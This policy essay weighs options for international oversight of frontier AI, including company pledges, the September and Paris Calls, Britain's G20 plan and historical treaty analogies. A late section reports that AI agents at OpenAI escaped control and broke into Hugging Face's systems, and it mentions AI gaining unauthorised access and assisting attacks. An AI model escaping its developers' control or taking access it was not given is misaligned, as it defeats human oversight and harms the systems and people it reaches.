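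*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, records that the signatories included influential people and that Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company. But most employees did not sign. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also by thezvi, includes Wang's guess that the eventual total of nearly 1,400 signatories was roughly 8–10% of frontier laboratories' staff. The request was also cautious, since a company could support research on verification for years without accepting an inspector with the power to stop a training run.

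Amodei made more specific proposals to the Security Council on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports three of them.

| Amodei's proposal | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Little change for companies that already forbid this use |
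| Systems that let states assess frontier models and verify commitments | Outside access to models, and perhaps to data centres |
| Common global tests for misuse and loss of control, with notification of serious incidents | Agreed methods, and disclosure of failures |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards, rapid incident reporting and secure channels for sharing information about threats. Neither he nor Amodei is reported to have proposed a standing body with its own inspectors, but Amodei's second proposal would need something close to one. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave it to companies to prevent disaster (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

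Yoshua Bengio accepted the need for international rules but rejected the companies' explanation for how fast they were moving. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, and he blamed the companies' own choices. At the same meeting, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. Two months later he announced a delay, which gives some idea of what a company will do on its own.

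### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making a system act in line with human values and intentions). He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work was not far enough along by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

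The effect on the whole field is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can use what they learn when the training run starts.

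Anthropic also began an experiment that may matter more, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping to this rule while AI increasingly speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that this would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. It assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

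The estimates suggest that a company would take a significant commercial risk to give the world very little delay. They don't count other benefits, such as making that model harder to steal or encouraging competitors to do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the second benefit a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This may work well for practices that require little sacrifice, but a competitor is less likely to copy a delay that would lose it half its lead.

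Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the delay. They never saw the original start date, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The company did mention the delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could have brought legal penalties. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. Investors may have liked the news, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence that caution raises a company's share price.

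### Do companies want equal rules or fewer competitors?

Companies may support common rules because cautious companies would then be less likely to fall behind their rivals. But they might also want rules that only large firms can afford to follow. A licence costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in annual sales, and 20% for one with $100 million.

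White House adviser David Sacks made the second accusation in October 2025, when he said Clark was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Albergotti, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). Regulatory capture is an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei's concern was genuine. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that after Amodei's November essay, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argued that rules for laboratories with large legal teams would let incumbents write those rules and keep newcomers out.

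A company can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that help its own business. Every executive at the Security Council could gain commercially from something he requested. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, for example, wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do and wider use of open-source AI. His company had just been the victim of secretive agents, but it also makes money from open models.

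Amodei's proposals are some evidence against capture. He wants licensed outsiders to test frontier models and the government to be able to block dangerous ones. A small firm that doesn't train frontier models would escape most of these rules, although the cost of complying could discourage it from trying to become a frontier developer. A waiting period for the most capable models would also slow the leading company first. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws, which many companies would welcome because they would face fewer rules.

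But Anthropic has not yet had to accept much that it doesn't control. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share sale, which raised $81 billion in November. Karpf also doubts Amodei's suggestion that embedded evaluators resemble bank supervisors, because supervisors can rely on serious government penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company can write a critical report but can't fine the company.

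Governments could learn more from how companies respond to detailed bills.

| Detail in a bill | Response if companies want equal rules | Response if they want fewer competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Small developers are exempt until they train a frontier model | Support, as long as all serious rivals are covered | Pressure to cover small developers too |
| The wait is longest for the most capable model | Support even from the leader | Opposition from the leader |
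| A public body chooses the testers and the tests | Acceptance | Demands to choose the testers or write the tests |
| New entrants get free help with compliance | Little objection | Opposition |

A company could have good reasons to object to any one of these details, such as a badly designed test, so its responses to several bills would be better evidence. A change in its position after it gained or lost the lead would also be informative. If it supported such bills both when it led and when it trailed, its support would be hard to explain as an attempt to exclude competitors.

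Even companies that want equal rules may not need an international institution to get them. The closest rivals of Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly other American companies, and a federal law could bind them all. Amodei lists global coordination last among his three steps, though he says they need not happen in order. Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown would be far too short, because making superintelligent AI safe may take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter. If he is right, American companies could get the federal law they are asking for and still face the same pressure to hurry once Chinese developers caught up.

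## Could other countries build it, or would it take a crisis?

Countries that do not lead in AI can found an institution without waiting for the leading states, if they can find something useful for it to do. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began looking for partners in September 2026, after staff at AI companies publicly warned about the speed of development. He said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). Five days later, on 21 September, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the September 2026 Call at the UN.

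### The September 2026 Call

The signatories made three demands, according to the text from the President of the Republic of Finland. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including compulsory tests before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA.

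The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down, even though they cited warnings that development could outpace governments' ability to manage the risks. They also did not define the thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and that governments would still have to negotiate the details. The vague wording probably made the statement easier to sign. "Enable verification", for example, could mean sending inspectors into data centres or only agreeing on how to run a test.

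The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Just over half the countries are European, but the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa also signed, as did ministers from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had signed WAICO's founding agreement two months earlier, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two agreements. Early lists differed on whether France had signed, but the Finnish list omits it, along with Britain, the United States and China.

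Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October. Experts from interested governments were then due to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Attending a meeting commits a government to even less than signing the Call did, so the higher number is evidence of interest more than of support.

France followed with its own text on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, some of whom signed a declaration. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to put non-sensitive test results in a public repository, improve warnings about serious incidents and study a new mechanism for international cooperation, according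 to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to admit qualified outside evaluators and build in ways to shut down their systems. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability rules for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

Only six states signed the Paris text: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had already backed the September Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. Treasury Secretary Bessent took part for the United States but did not sign, and neither did Britain or Japan, which also attended. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limits on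 risk, so each company can still decide which dangers are acceptable.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments are neglecting powers they already have. He argued that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing European rules and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right that the EU needs no treaty to fine a company that sells in Europe. But Norway or Kenya can't prosecute executives in California, and a government can enforce its own laws while it negotiates a global agreement.

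### Why Britain prefers the G20

A day after the launch of the September Call, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles for each country to apply, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

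The G20's main attraction is that the United States and China both belong to it. They could agree on common standards there without a treaty. Britain also has a relationship with the United States to protect. Its AI Security Institute works closely with the American government and the leading laboratories, and Burnham announced an AI alliance with the United States on the same trip.

On 30 November Burnham called the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives its four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The principle of independent checks comes closest to what the September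 signatories want, but the four principles do not include a new organisation to carry out the checks.

A G20 agreement would leave out many of the most active countries. Only five of the 20 behind the September Call have their own G20 seats, and Finland and Norway do not. The G20 also works by consensus, so the American government could remove anything it regarded as global regulation. G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait that long to act (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

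Officials in London seem to know how difficult this will be. In a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, one person familiar with the talks described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", and another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. But Burnham would need American and Chinese approval. Politico expected him to begin private talks rather than take any major step when he takes over the presidency from Trump in Miami in December.

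Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to look for ways their initiatives could support each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The G20 could agree on principles with both leading AI states taking part, while the September signatories design a body to check compliance. The danger is that Britain will wait for American consent while the other countries wait for Britain.

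### The order that switched off two models

The American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for 18 days, which gave other governments a practical reason to want a say in such decisions. In the House of Lords on 23 June, a member said the restrictions showed how far decisions made overseas could determine access to frontier AI (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Britain had no vote on the order, although it has one of the world's most capable AI testing institutes.

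An international institution could have examined the reported weakness in the models' safeguards and told other governments whether a suspension was justified. It could also have arranged exceptions in advance, such as extra time for a hospital to move to another system. The United States might have ignored its advice, but other countries would at least have had an independent account of the danger.

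The June order also gives dependent countries a reason to be careful. A government that joins a coalition against American wishes now knows that Washington can withdraw a model its ministries and companies rely on. The published reason for the order was a security concern, not punishment, but a finance minister asked to approve strict rules for American developers may reasonably ask what would happen if the models were withdrawn again, perhaps for longer than 18 days.

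Some governments had begun to reduce this dependence before June. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February to build up their own AI capacity, according to the AI Governance Tracker, and Finland may join. In March, Canadian and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore working together on frontier models designed for safety, as set out in the Norwegian government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026). EU leaders discussed their reliance on foreign models, chips and cloud services in Dublin on 13 November, InfoCom reports.

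Independence would be expensive. The European Commission estimates that the EU needs at least €500 billion of investment for "tech sovereignty", but it is mobilising about €30 billion for seven large AI computing centres (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*). Anthropic raised more than twice that €30 billion from its share sale in November. If European countries did build frontier models, they would be harder to intimidate, but they would also have trade secrets and national companies to protect, which might make them less willing to support inspections than they are now.

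### How Germany and its partners founded an energy agency

Germany and its partners created the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) partly because they disliked how the International Energy Agency (IEA) did its job. Rich oil-importing countries had founded the IEA in 1974, after an oil embargo. By the 2000s, supporters of wind and solar power complained that it favoured fossil fuels and nuclear energy and repeatedly underestimated how fast renewables would grow. The IEA also admitted only members of the OECD, which kept out most developing countries.

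The German politician Hermann Scheer had campaigned for a separate agency since 1990. The idea made little progress through the UN, so Germany, Denmark and Spain eventually gathered supporters themselves. In January 2009, 75 countries signed IRENA's statute in Bonn. The United States, China, Japan and Britain were not among them. The statute needed only 25 ratifications, from any of the signatories, and took effect in July 2010.

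IRENA's founders had expertise and money to offer. Germany, Denmark and Spain were among the leaders in wind and solar power, and their companies stood to gain if other countries bought more of it. The UAE, which won the contest to host the headquarters, promised $350 million in cheap loans for projects in developing countries. IRENA could be useful even without the powers that stayed out, because advice on planning a wind farm is just as good whether or not China is a member.

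Joining was also easy, because IRENA collects data, gives advice and helps train officials but can't order a member to build anything. The United States and Japan signed within six months, and China joined a few years later. When Trump ordered the United States to leave in January 2026, IRENA lost a large contributor but could continue its work. The founders had got around reluctant powers by creating an organisation that could work without them.

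### How the landmine treaty went ahead without the largest armies

The landmine treaty went further, because its members gave up a weapon. Governments had first tried to restrict mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the consensus forum where talks on autonomous weapons later stalled. The mine negotiations ended in May 1996 with modest limits. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997.

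Austria drafted a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and governments completed it in Oslo in September 1997. Under the conference's rules they could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, so no country had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, and withdrew its support when the others refused. In December, 122 countries signed. The treaty took effect in March 1999, after 40 countries had ratified it. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

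The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of charities, had spent five years showing the public what mines did to farmers and children. Many military officers also considered the weapon replaceable. And each government could do its share alone, since a mine destroyed in Mozambique can't injure anyone there even if Russia keeps millions in storage. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Recorded casualties fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to below 4,000 in 2013, though the end of several wars contributed.

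Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the ban between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Finland, Estonia and Latvia were among the countries behind the September Call a few months later. The five withdrawals show that a treaty can lose the members most threatened by a power that never signed it. Members of an AI agreement might likewise leave if they came to believe that outsiders were gaining a dangerous lead.

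### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

| Condition | IRENA | Landmine treaty | AI coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders control what the institution needs | Yes, they led in wind and solar power | Yes, they could destroy their own mines | Partly: they have skilled testers but few frontier models |
| It is useful without the major powers | Yes | Largely | Yes for testing and advice, much less for limits on training |
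| Members give up little | Yes | Mostly, though some later changed their minds | Yes for countries without frontier developers |
| The public can see the harm | Less important | Yes | Only in scattered incidents so far |
| It can start without named countries | Yes, after 25 ratifications | Yes, after 40 | Yes, if the founders write the treaty that way |

A coalition could copy IRENA almost immediately by setting up an agency that tested models on sale in member countries, collected incident reports and lent experts to governments that had none. Companies might still withhold their newest models, but the agency could test released ones as any customer can. It would also write its own account of the risks, so members would have one that neither leading state had written.

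The landmine treaty is harder to copy. If the 20 countries behind the September Call banned dangerous training runs at home, they would mostly be giving up something they don't do, because the United States and China have most of the computing power. A ban could stop developers from moving to one of these countries to escape regulation and might make such training less respectable, but it would not directly affect the laboratories that worry the signatories most.

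### What leverage would a coalition have?

Speakers on a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* argued that countries such as Singapore and Malaysia could influence AI safety by pooling resources, using their markets and trying out new regulation. The panel thought the next 12 to 24 months would be critical.

Market access is the easiest leverage to use. Suppose a company has annual sales of $20 billion, and a new safety test would cost it $500 million a year. If a country that provides 1% of those sales required the test, the company would leave, because it would lose only $200 million in sales. If 20 such countries required the same test, leaving would cost it $4 billion. The EU already has leverage on this scale. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or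 $600 million in this example.

Countries that threaten to exclude a product must be ready to go without it. Their businesses might fall behind competitors that still had the best models, and voters might blame their own government. Few members of the coalition would want to carry out the threat, so it would do best with tests that companies could pass at a reasonable cost. The coalition's rules, like the EU's, would miss models that companies use only inside their own laboratories.

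Countries could exert more pressure through chip equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for those machines. The Dutch and German leaders signed the September Call. In principle, their governments could block equipment sales to chip factories that supplied uninspected data centres.

The governments of countries that make chipmaking equipment have real power over the supply of chips, but using it against the United States would risk a trade war with an ally that protects them militarily. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in California, so the United States could retaliate by cutting off those parts. Restricting equipment exports would first hurt chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea, and chips already in data centres would keep working. South Korea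 makes most of the advanced memory that AI chips need, and Japan makes many of the chemicals and tools, but neither country signed the September Call at its launch.

Governments have less control over talent because they can't order researchers to come home. According to the American think tank MacroPolo, only about a quarter of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from countries other than the United States and China. A coalition could more easily share the experts it already has. Burnham has offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which could train testers for a new agency.

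A coalition might carry out its first real inspections at data centres. Companies want land, electricity and quick permits. In 2025, OpenAI announced plans for large sites in Norway and the UAE, both of which supported the September Call. A host government could grant permits only to owners that declared large training runs and admitted international inspectors. It wouldn't need a treaty with the United States. If several hosts set the same conditions, a company would find it harder to bargain for weaker ones by threatening to build elsewhere.

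The company could still build in Texas. But inspectors at even a few sites would learn how to count chips and check training records without exposing trade secrets, and American and Chinese officials could see whether the methods worked. Host governments might also face some pressure from Washington, which a country that needs American chips to fill its data centres would find hard to ignore.

### Would a crisis break the deadlock?

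The British think tank Chatham House argued in March 2026 that only a crisis may break the deadlock over AI governance, citing the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. It advised governments to prepare treaty texts and technical bodies beforehand. A government that rejects inspectors while the danger is hypothetical might accept them after a disaster, but it would have little time to design a system from scratch.

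The financial crisis supports this argument best. The American bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and G20 leaders held their first summit two months later. In April 2009 they agreed to create the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks across the world's financial system. They moved quickly because they were enlarging a forum of regulators that had existed since 1999, and because the largest economies were losing so much money that the leaders didn't need to be persuaded there was a problem. Even so, the Board isn't based on a treaty and can't compel a country to follow its recommendations.

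WannaCry had a weaker effect. In May 2017 the malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. A month later, a UN group of experts on cybersecurity failed to agree on a report, because its members still disagreed about how international law applied. Hospitals and companies updated their software, and several governments blamed North Korea, but the attack did not lead to a treaty or an inspectorate.

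COVID-19 led to a treaty, though slowly. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency in January 2020, and its members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. The United States had withdrawn from the talks by then, and the members left the details of sharing virus samples and vaccines to a later annex. Existing organisations provided help sooner. Gavi and its partners set up a vaccine-sharing scheme within months, although rich countries still bought most of the early doses.

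Preparation made a clearer difference after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. By September, governments had adopted two conventions at the IAEA, under which countries must notify others of a serious nuclear accident and can ask for help. The IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so diplomats had a text to start from. A convention on the safety of the reactors themselves followed only in 1994. It set general duties and left inspection to national regulators.

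A technical body can start work before its treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 will enter into force only after 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its preparatory commission has still built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. An AI coalition could fund a similar commission to train inspectors and develop ways of checking chips. The coalition should probably avoid listing countries that must ratify its treaty, because each would have a veto.

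A crisis could also make cooperation harder. If a Chinese model helped criminals shut down American hospitals, the American government might cut off more trade and speed up its own programme. Washington issued the June order quickly and alone, in response to an alarming report. A disaster would change the leader's choice in the earlier race calculation only if it convinced the leader that continuing was more dangerous than sharing the result. An accident large enough to do that might cause harm that no institution could repair, so it makes sense to prepare for a crisis but not to rely on one.

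### What governments did after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI, a leading AI company, lost control of its own agents, which escaped into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident is a small test of the crisis argument. The table lists the main international responses in the five months that followed, along with Britain's plans.

| Date in 2026 | Response | New international duties |
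|---|---|---|
| September | UN scientific panel publishes a brief on loss of human control | None |
| 21 September | Leaders launch the September Call | None |
| 22 September | Britain promises to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency | None |
| 23 September | Security Council holds its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI | None |
| September | United States and China agree to set up an incident channel | Details unsettled |
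| 28 October | Leaders from 31 countries discuss the September Call | None |
| 9 November | Six states sign the Paris Call | Voluntary promises on testing and incident reports |
| 13 November | EU leaders hold their first strategic debate on AI | None; they return to the subject in February 2027 |
| November | Guterres asks for a global framework within a year | None |
| 30 November | Burnham sets out the Manchester Compact and creates a cabinet committee on AI | None |

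The incident was not the only cause. The September signatories mentioned AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, but did not name OpenAI. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the panel's brief together with the Call, which suggests that concern about loss of control had spread beyond one event. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Burnham's warning in November drew on a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development.

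Governments paid much more attention to AI after July, but accepted almost no new obligations. By contrast, they adopted two conventions within five months of Chernobyl. Much of the difference must be due to the scale of the harm, since Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe, while the agents broke into a company's computers. A larger AI accident might therefore produce a stronger response, but the incident counts against the idea that any clear warning will be enough.

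Governments may get several more warnings of this size. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry in November, and that the country had seen more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. A series of moderate incidents could gradually persuade governments to act, or governments could get used to them, as many did with cybercrime.

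A prepared text would probably be most useful for incident reporting. The Paris signatories have promised to improve their warnings, and Singapore's foreign minister wants cross-border reporting in a UN framework convention. Diplomats could adapt the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, but they would first have to define a serious AI incident, decide how quickly a government must report one, and require companies to tell their governments. The United States and China could join without admitting inspectors to a laboratory. If they refused, a treaty that needed only 25 or 40 ratifications could take effect without them, but it would not cover the countries most likely to have a serious incident to report.
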